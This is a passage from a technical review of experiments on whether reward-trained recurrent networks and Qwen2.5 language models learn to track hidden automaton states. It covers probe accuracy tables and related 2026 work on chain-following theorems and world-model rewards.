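| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

With the state loss, agents played almost perfectly up to k = 9 and reached 0.89 of the optimum on mod_11. It made little difference on mod_2 and mod_3, where PPO already did well.

Allchin describes the benefit on simple tasks as almost nothing, but parity is an exception. The probe gap on parity was +0.28 with the state loss and +0.13 for PPO alone in the optimizer comparison. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, because the optimizer comparison used half as many episodes per update. Reward shaping had a similar effect on parity.

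The state loss is mainly useful as a reference point, because computing it requires the correct state at every step, which is the information the agent is supposed to work out.

### Predicting the emitted symbols

Allchin next tried predicting the symbol emitted at the current step, an objective that needs no labels. It did not help on parity or mod_3 and sometimes lowered reward.

The rules of the tasks explain why. The environment's symbols don't depend on the state, so tracking the state can't help predict them. The agent's own symbols can depend on the state only if the policy already uses it, and then the head is predicting the agent's choice from the same activity that produced it. Learning to predict either kind of symbol therefore does little to make a network that ignores the state start tracking it.

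### An observation channel that sometimes reveals the state

To make prediction useful, Allchin added a second observation channel to mod_5. At every step, this channel shows one extra symbol, which identifies the current state with probability β and is otherwise random. The agent isn't told which symbols are random. An optional head predicts each channel symbol before it appears.

If the channel has five symbols, one for each remainder, then at β = 0.1 it shows the correct one with probability 0.1 + 0.9/5, or 28%, and each wrong one with probability 18%. A single reading therefore raises the probability of the remainder it indicates from 20% to only 28%. An agent that has learned the rule can calculate the remainder exactly from the digits, so the channel doesn't change the best possible success rate, and any improvement must come from better learning.

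The table compares results with and without the prediction loss. The agents in the top left cell had no channel, and the others had a channel with the stated β.

| Information in the channel | Terminal reward alone | With the prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reward 0.50, probe gap +0.17 | Reward 0.50, probe gap +0.14 |
| β = 0.1 | Reward 0.90, probe gap +0.38 | Reward 0.93, probe gap +0.47 |

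Predicting pure noise did not help. Slightly informative observations helped a great deal, even when terminal reward was the only training signal. Copying the latest channel symbol, which is wrong 72% of the time, can't alone explain the probe gap of +0.38. This supports one part of the weaker claim, that recovery depends on the observations.

Adding the prediction loss at β = 0.1 raised the probe gap to about the level reached with the state loss. It had a small effect on reward at ordinary episode lengths, but raised normalized reward from 0.61 to 0.80 on episodes of 65 to 128 steps. The spread between runs on these long episodes also grew from 0.03 to 0.14, so some agents benefited much more than others.

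Each result in the top row comes from only three runs, and each in the bottom row from five. Terminal reward alone did better in the larger set of mod_5 runs described earlier than in the table. Compared with those runs, the channel by itself added 0.18 to the reward instead of 0.40, and 0.14 to the probe gap instead of about 0.2, so the table probably overstates how much the channel helped.

The channel works even though it carries little information. At β = 0.1, each reading carries at most 0.027 bits about the state, or about half a bit over an average 18-step episode, while the final reward carries up to 0.72 bits when the agent plays randomly. The channel's advantage is that each reading concerns the state at that moment, before later random symbols can hide it. This fits the earlier conclusion that a shortage of bits isn't the main obstacle.

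It is less obvious why the channel helps when no loss requires the agent to predict it. The channel may let the agent improve gradually. Acting on the latest reading wins slightly more often than guessing. Combining several readings wins more often still, but only if the memory updates the remainder correctly between them. Terminal reward could then reinforce each small improvement, as it did when agents learned to reproduce ten symbols in reverse. Allchin did not test this explanation.

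At β = 1, the channel shows the state at every step, so an agent can play perfectly by reading the latest symbol and remembering nothing. An agent trained with the prediction loss reached optimal reward at this setting on the automaton for divisibility by seven, but a more revealing channel is not necessarily a better test of memory. The smallest nonzero β tested on mod_5 was 0.1, and even smaller values might be enough.

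Prediction can teach an agent about hidden state only if the observations depend on that state. The sounds in the tiger task did, which may be why a prediction objective helped there. But this dependence isn't sufficient, because an agent may be able to predict accurately from recent observations alone, as when it predicts the next image.

### What a successful remedy proves

If a network learns to track the hidden state after researchers add a loss or an observation, its capacity was not the obstacle. This result doesn't rule out that terminal reward could have taught it the same thing.

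On mod_3, reward alone raised A2C's probe gap to +0.34 in Allchin's longer runs. After standard training, A2C's gap was close to zero, while PPO with the state loss reached +0.36. Without the longer runs, terminal reward might have seemed inadequate.

Nobody has reported the same test for PPO on mod_5, so the agents may have learned something from the channel that they would have learned later from reward. The improvement on the larger counters also doesn't show which obstacle the state loss removed. The loss gives the network a target at every step, makes the training signal less noisy, and adds training on short strings, and any of these could explain the improvement.

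## Language models that begin with part of the state

The networks in Allchin's main experiments started with random weights, so a successful probe after training was good evidence that they had learned from the reward. A pretrained language model has already learned to predict large amounts of text, and it may represent part of a task's state before reinforcement learning begins. The baseline therefore has to be the frozen model, with its pretrained weights unchanged, rather than chance. In mod_5, guessing the remainder would be right 20% of the time, but Allchin measured 61% probe accuracy in a language model that had received no reward. If a probe also reached 61% after training on reward, that would not show that the training had improved the model's representation of the remainder.

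### Probing Qwen2.5 before and after supervised training

Allchin adapted the hidden-automaton tasks for Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024. The model reads each episode as a log of tool calls and their results. Arbitrary words stand for the symbols, and the prompt leaves out the automaton's rule, so the model can't simply recognize the task as divisibility by five. On each step it controls, the model answers with one token and writes no reasoning. If it could write out its reasoning, it might keep the remainder in that text, where a probe of its internal activity could miss it.

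These results use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each state so that rare states count as much as common ones. In eight-step episodes of mod_5, a linear probe on the frozen 3-billion-weight model scored 0.61, where chance is 0.20. On parity it scored 0.75, where chance is 0.50. In 24-step episodes of mod_5, the probe scored only 0.09 above chance on this model and 0.14 above chance on the 7-billion-weight version.

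A probe could score well on short episodes even if the model wasn't counting, because there are only four possible histories after two symbols and the probe can learn which remainder goes with each. The scores show how much of the state was readable before reinforcement learning. They don't show how much of that came from pretraining, because Allchin compared the frozen model with chance, not with the same transformer at random weights.

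Allchin next tried to measure how well these models could represent the state when trained on the correct answers, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The table shows the range of recovery across models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| mod_3 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.23–0.25 |
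| mod_5 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.17–0.19 |
| mod_7 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.13–0.17 |

Recovery fell as episodes grew longer, and larger models did no better. At 24 steps, the largest and smallest models were within 0.04 of each other on every counter. Allchin left parity out of this comparison because its results at 24 steps were unstable. They ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, and each model had only one training run.

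These figures are much weaker than the capacity bound for the GRU, which represented the counters perfectly. Allchin treats them as a lower limit on what the models could represent, because longer or different training might do better. On the same scale, the frozen 3-billion-weight model's score of 0.61 on mod_5 corresponds to a recovery of about 0.51, and training on the correct states raised it only to 0.53. At 24 steps, recovery rose from about 0.11 to 0.17. If the two measurements are comparable, the add-on changed very little, and the low figures may reflect weak training more than a limit of the models.

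### Training on reward without written reasoning

Allchin then trained the models on terminal reward, beginning with eight-step episodes of mod_5. The first method was a basic policy gradient that compared each episode's reward with the average for a group. It made the model worse, and reward drifted below the level of random play.

The second method was PPO with a value function and GAE. On workflow_api, the task of completing a series of steps, it raised reward where the basic method had stalled. On mod_5, it made no progress in 300 iterations. Two of three runs ended at 0.53 of the best possible reward, close to where they had been after the first iteration, and the third fell to 0.27, below the 0.36 that random play earns. PPO neither added the state nor removed it, since the probe scored 0.30 to 0.43 above chance after training, compared with 0.41 for the frozen model.

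This failure is weak evidence about terminal reward. The GRU learned part of the larger counters from the same kind of reward, but with about 30 times as many updates, by Allchin's estimate.

For mod_7, Allchin used the eight-step version described earlier, in which a policy that remembers only the last four symbols can earn 0.96 of the optimum. All six runs of the 3-billion-weight model plateaued for a time between 0.47 and 0.68. Five then peaked between 0.95 and 1.05, where any value above 1 is sampling error. Four of those later collapsed to 0.13, below the 0.18 that random play earns, and the fifth returned to the plateau.

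Allchin saved and probed several versions of the model from three of these runs. The table shows the run that peaked and then returned to the plateau.

| Point in training | Share of the best possible reward | Linear probe's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Iteration 135 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Iteration 195 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Iteration 210 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Iteration 225 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
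| Iteration 300 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Before training, the probe could read most of the state, yet the model earned little more reward than random play. Later, reward was high both when the probe scored perfectly and 15 iterations afterwards, when it scored 0.46. Across all three runs, probe scores at the token where the model makes its choice were lower for 10 of the 11 trained versions than for the frozen model. Some of this decline may only mean that the state became harder for a linear probe to read. At the end of the episode log at iteration 225, a nonlinear probe scored 0.99 and a linear probe scored 0.62.

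Two other saved policies had collapsed, each earning 0.06 of the optimum, but probes could still read the state. A linear probe scored 0.78 on one, and a nonlinear probe scored 0.90 on the other. Allchin interprets these as cases where the policy failed but the representation remained.

Simple policies might explain much of this pattern. Always sending 0 earns more than half the optimum, as noted earlier, which would put the model in the middle of the plateau. Always sending 1 earns about 0.06, the same as the collapsed policies. The model may have settled on 0 and later switched to 1. If so, the probe scores after the collapse are weaker evidence of state tracking than they appear, because in a string of almost all 1s, the remainder after each step is largely predictable from the step number. Probing on randomly played episodes, as Allchin did with the GRUs, would avoid this problem.

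The peaks are also uncertain evidence of full state tracking. The four policies saved from the peaks earned rewards between 0.86 and 0.96 when Allchin re-evaluated them, and a policy that remembers only four symbols could earn that much. The perfect probe score at iteration 195 is better evidence that at least one of the four policies represented the whole state.

Allchin calls the language-model experiments a preliminary feasibility check and keeps them out of the paper's main claims. They cover one family of models, with few runs and small training budgets. They also couldn't produce the failure Allchin most wanted to find, a model with high reward and no readable state. In short episodes, the state was readable from the start and training didn't erase it. In long episodes, where the frozen model was near chance, no training method raised reward, and even supervised training recovered little.

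### Letting the model write the state down

Most language models that learn from reward can write out intermediate steps, so they can store the state in their text. A model tracking parity through 1, 0, 1 could write "odd, odd, even". It then needs only the last word it wrote and the next symbol to update the state, though it still has to learn the rule for doing so.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward for the final answer can teach such a rule. The model is given a shuffled list of links that form two separate chains, such as A→D→F→B and C→E→H→G, followed by a starting point. It has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If the starting point is D, the model can write F and then B. It stops at the first endpoint it writes, and the reward is 1 if that endpoint is correct.

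The prompt contains all the links, so nothing in the task is hidden, but the model still has to work out where it is in the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every version of the task in a single step, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Their proof starts from the problem of combining a long series of reorderings of five objects. That problem is a permutation automaton with one state for each of the 120 possible orders.

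A single-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes the intermediate points. It could earn the reward by following the chain straight to the correct end, or by moving back and forth along it for a long time before getting there. The reward doesn't penalize wasted steps, so it was unclear which method the model would learn.

To answer this, Ran-Milo and colleagues study a simplified one-layer transformer trained with exact policy gradients. They assume that it begins with a slight preference for moving forward over moving backward, and with some chance of switching chains. Because the model treats all points alike, three probabilities describe its behaviour: stepping forward, stepping backward and switching chains. The proof also tracks long jumps, which change the distance to the end of the chain by at least two. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end.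 Its chance of success from a starting point v is therefore

S(v) = (1 − h(v)) × S₀(v) + ½ h(v),

where h(v) is the chance of making at least one long jump and S₀(v) is the chance of success without one.

A model that starts far from the end gets almost no signal from the reward to improve, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise makes a long jump. If it starts two steps from the end, it avoids a jump 64% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time. Raising the forward probability to 81% raises its success rate by 0.8 percentage points. If it starts 50 steps from the end, it almost always jumps at some point, and the same improvement raises its success rate by only 0.0006 percentage points.

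Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training examples starts within a few steps of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability as close to 1 as desired, in a training time that grows with the square of the chain's length. The learned rule works from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. The first result also requires the remaining examples to start far from the end, with none at intermediate distances, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof.

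The obstacle resembles the one in parity, where later random symbols hide the effect of an early action. But in the chain task, the randomness comes from the model's own mistakes. Short examples teach it to make fewer mistakes, and it can then learn from longer ones. In parity, the environment keeps adding random symbols however well the agent plays, which may be why A2C failed there even though it trained on some very short episodes.

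### Testing the theorem

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer without most of the theorem's simplifications, using small random initial weights and sampled episodes. With chains of 12 points and a mixture of starting positions, it answered correctly 99.3% of the time and followed the chain step by step in 94.2% of cases. In another experiment, they trained it only on examples that started at most four steps from the end. It then solved every test example, up to 11 steps away, by following the chain.

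They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which the value of one variable depends on others. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. On test problems at difficulty level 15, a model trained only on problems at that level answered 52.9% correctly, while one trained on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 answered 96.2% correctly. A model trained on a mixture that stopped at level 10 still answered 91.6% correctly. Training only on very easy problems didn't work.

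To test whether easy problems helped only by making the training data more varied, the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of hardest problems and the amount of training. Easy problems still helped. The 52.9% score is a much milder failure than the theorem describes for very long chains, but the effect is in the same direction.

These experiments didn't probe the models' internal activity. For the equations, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions to a version with a single chain of variables as tracing the chain back and then calculating the values in order. This is good evidence that the written steps tracked the problem. It doesn't show whether the model could have tracked it without writing the steps, which Allchin's experiments tested.

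### Rewarding predictions about the environment

Written reasoning can also include predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes RWML, a method that trains a model to predict what it will observe after an action. For example, a household agent about to go to a countertop predicts which objects it will find there. A separate model converts the prediction and the actual observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. For structured replies from software tools, the researchers instead scored how much the wording of the prediction overlapped with that of the actual reply.

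They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, and τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses software tools to handle customer support requests. Success in both can depend on facts the agent can't see, such as whether a customer's phone is in airplane mode. Agents received the task reward only at the end of each episode. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed after different kinds of training.

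| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for predictions (RWML) | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RWML, then reward for task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Training on terminal reward alone worked very well on ALFWorld, and training the model to predict first (RWML) improved the result somewhat. On τ²-Bench, RWML alone helped about as much as terminal reward alone. When the researchers repeated the τ²-Bench evaluation with its official simulated customer and a higher step limit, RWML alone scored 45.3%, compared with 38.0% for terminal reward alone. Adding terminal reward after RWML raised the score only to 46.0%.

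The gains from RWML alone didn't come just from extra practice. Agents trained on the same data with a reward only for correctly formatted answers improved by about two points on ALFWorld and 0.3 on τ²-Bench. The agents trained with RWML and then on task success did have one more stage of training than those trained on task success alone. But another group also had an extra stage, learning to reproduce the next observation word for word before training on task success. They scored 80.4% on ALFWorld and 40.3% on τ²-Bench, well below the agents that started with RWML.

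RWML also made predictions much more accurate. On ALFWorld, human judges who didn't know which model had produced each prediction rated 11% correct before training and 67% after. On τ²-Bench, the share rose from 13% to 61%. The researchers didn't report the same measurement for agents trained only on task success, which might also have learned to predict the environment. The comparison with those agents therefore shows that training on predictions first led to better performance within the budgets tested, but not how much hidden state agents fail to learn from terminal reward.

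### What rewards for success leave out

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *From Outcomes to Steps*. They examined the value functions that PPO learns for language agents on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store. From a given point in an episode, they sampled several actions and played out each one several times to estimate how good it was. They checked whether the value function ranked the actions in the same order. Its accuracy fell at points farther from the end of the episode and approached chance in the farthest third.

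Some of that decline may come from the small number of trial runs rather than from the value function. If two early actions lead to success about equally often, a few runs can't establish which is better, and even a perfect value function would often disagree with the order estimated from those runs. The result shows that early actions received unreliable credit, but not that the agent had lost track of the state.

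Liu and colleagues added a second prediction, the probability that the task will eventually succeed, and gave actions credit for raising it, with less weight when the predictions were unreliable. They trained this prediction only on whether each episode succeeded. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 80.4% under PPO to 97.4% on ALFWorld, and from 68.7% to 83.8% on WebShop. As in Allchin's comparison of A2C and PPO, a better method made more use of information already available at the end of the episode.

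Pretrained models may be able to supply some of the missing credit. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked seven of these models which of two partly completed episodes had made more progress. The episodes came from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Without training for this, the models were right 92.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. When Zhao and colleagues used one model's judgments to reward progress during training, agents succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often on average than agents rewarded only for final success. Success rates improved in all six combinations of agent and environment.

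Recognizing progress in a written log is easier than keeping track of it while acting, because the log may contain an explicit statement that the agent has found an object or opened a door. The training experiment also used more than the agents' own knowledge. The judge had 32 billion weights, while the agents had between 3 and 7 billion, and it compared their progress with milestones from one successful expert run for each task.

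### Creating an ability or drawing it out

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them better at using abilities from pretraining. For state tracking, the main evidence for the second view comes from Allchin's Qwen2.5 runs. Before training on mod_7, a probe could read most of the state, but the model earned little reward. Training then raised the reward much more than the probe's accuracy, as one would expect if the model mostly learned to use what it already represented. On mod_5, reward training added nothing that the probe could detect.

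Other results suggest that the starting model matters. The theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues assumes a model that is already biased toward moving forward, and they describe training as amplifying this initial competence. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, a weaker starting model had difficulty turning better predictions into better decisions on τ²-Bench, while stronger ones improved substantially.

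Ran-Milo and colleagues, by contrast, trained a one-layer transformer from small random weights, without pretraining. It learned from final answers to follow chains, including chains almost three times as long as any it was trained on. Allchin's GRUs also started from random weights and learned to track remainders from terminal reward. These results show that reward can create the ability to track a state, but not that it usually does so in large language models.

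Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that takes the correct next step 60% of the time will complete an 11-step chain without a mistake in about 0.4% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will complete the chain in about 90% of attempts. This change can accurately be described as making an existing skill more reliable, if we look at single steps, or as letting the model do something it almost never did before, if we look at whole problems.

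A cleaner test for language models would use episodes in which the frozen model's probe score is at chance but supervised training shows that the model can represent the state. If terminal reward then made the state readable, the result could not be explained by a representation the probe could already detect after pretraining. Allchin's counters don't yet provide such episodes for Qwen2.5, because at eight steps the frozen model already represents part of the state, and at 24 steps supervised training recovers no more than a quarter of it.
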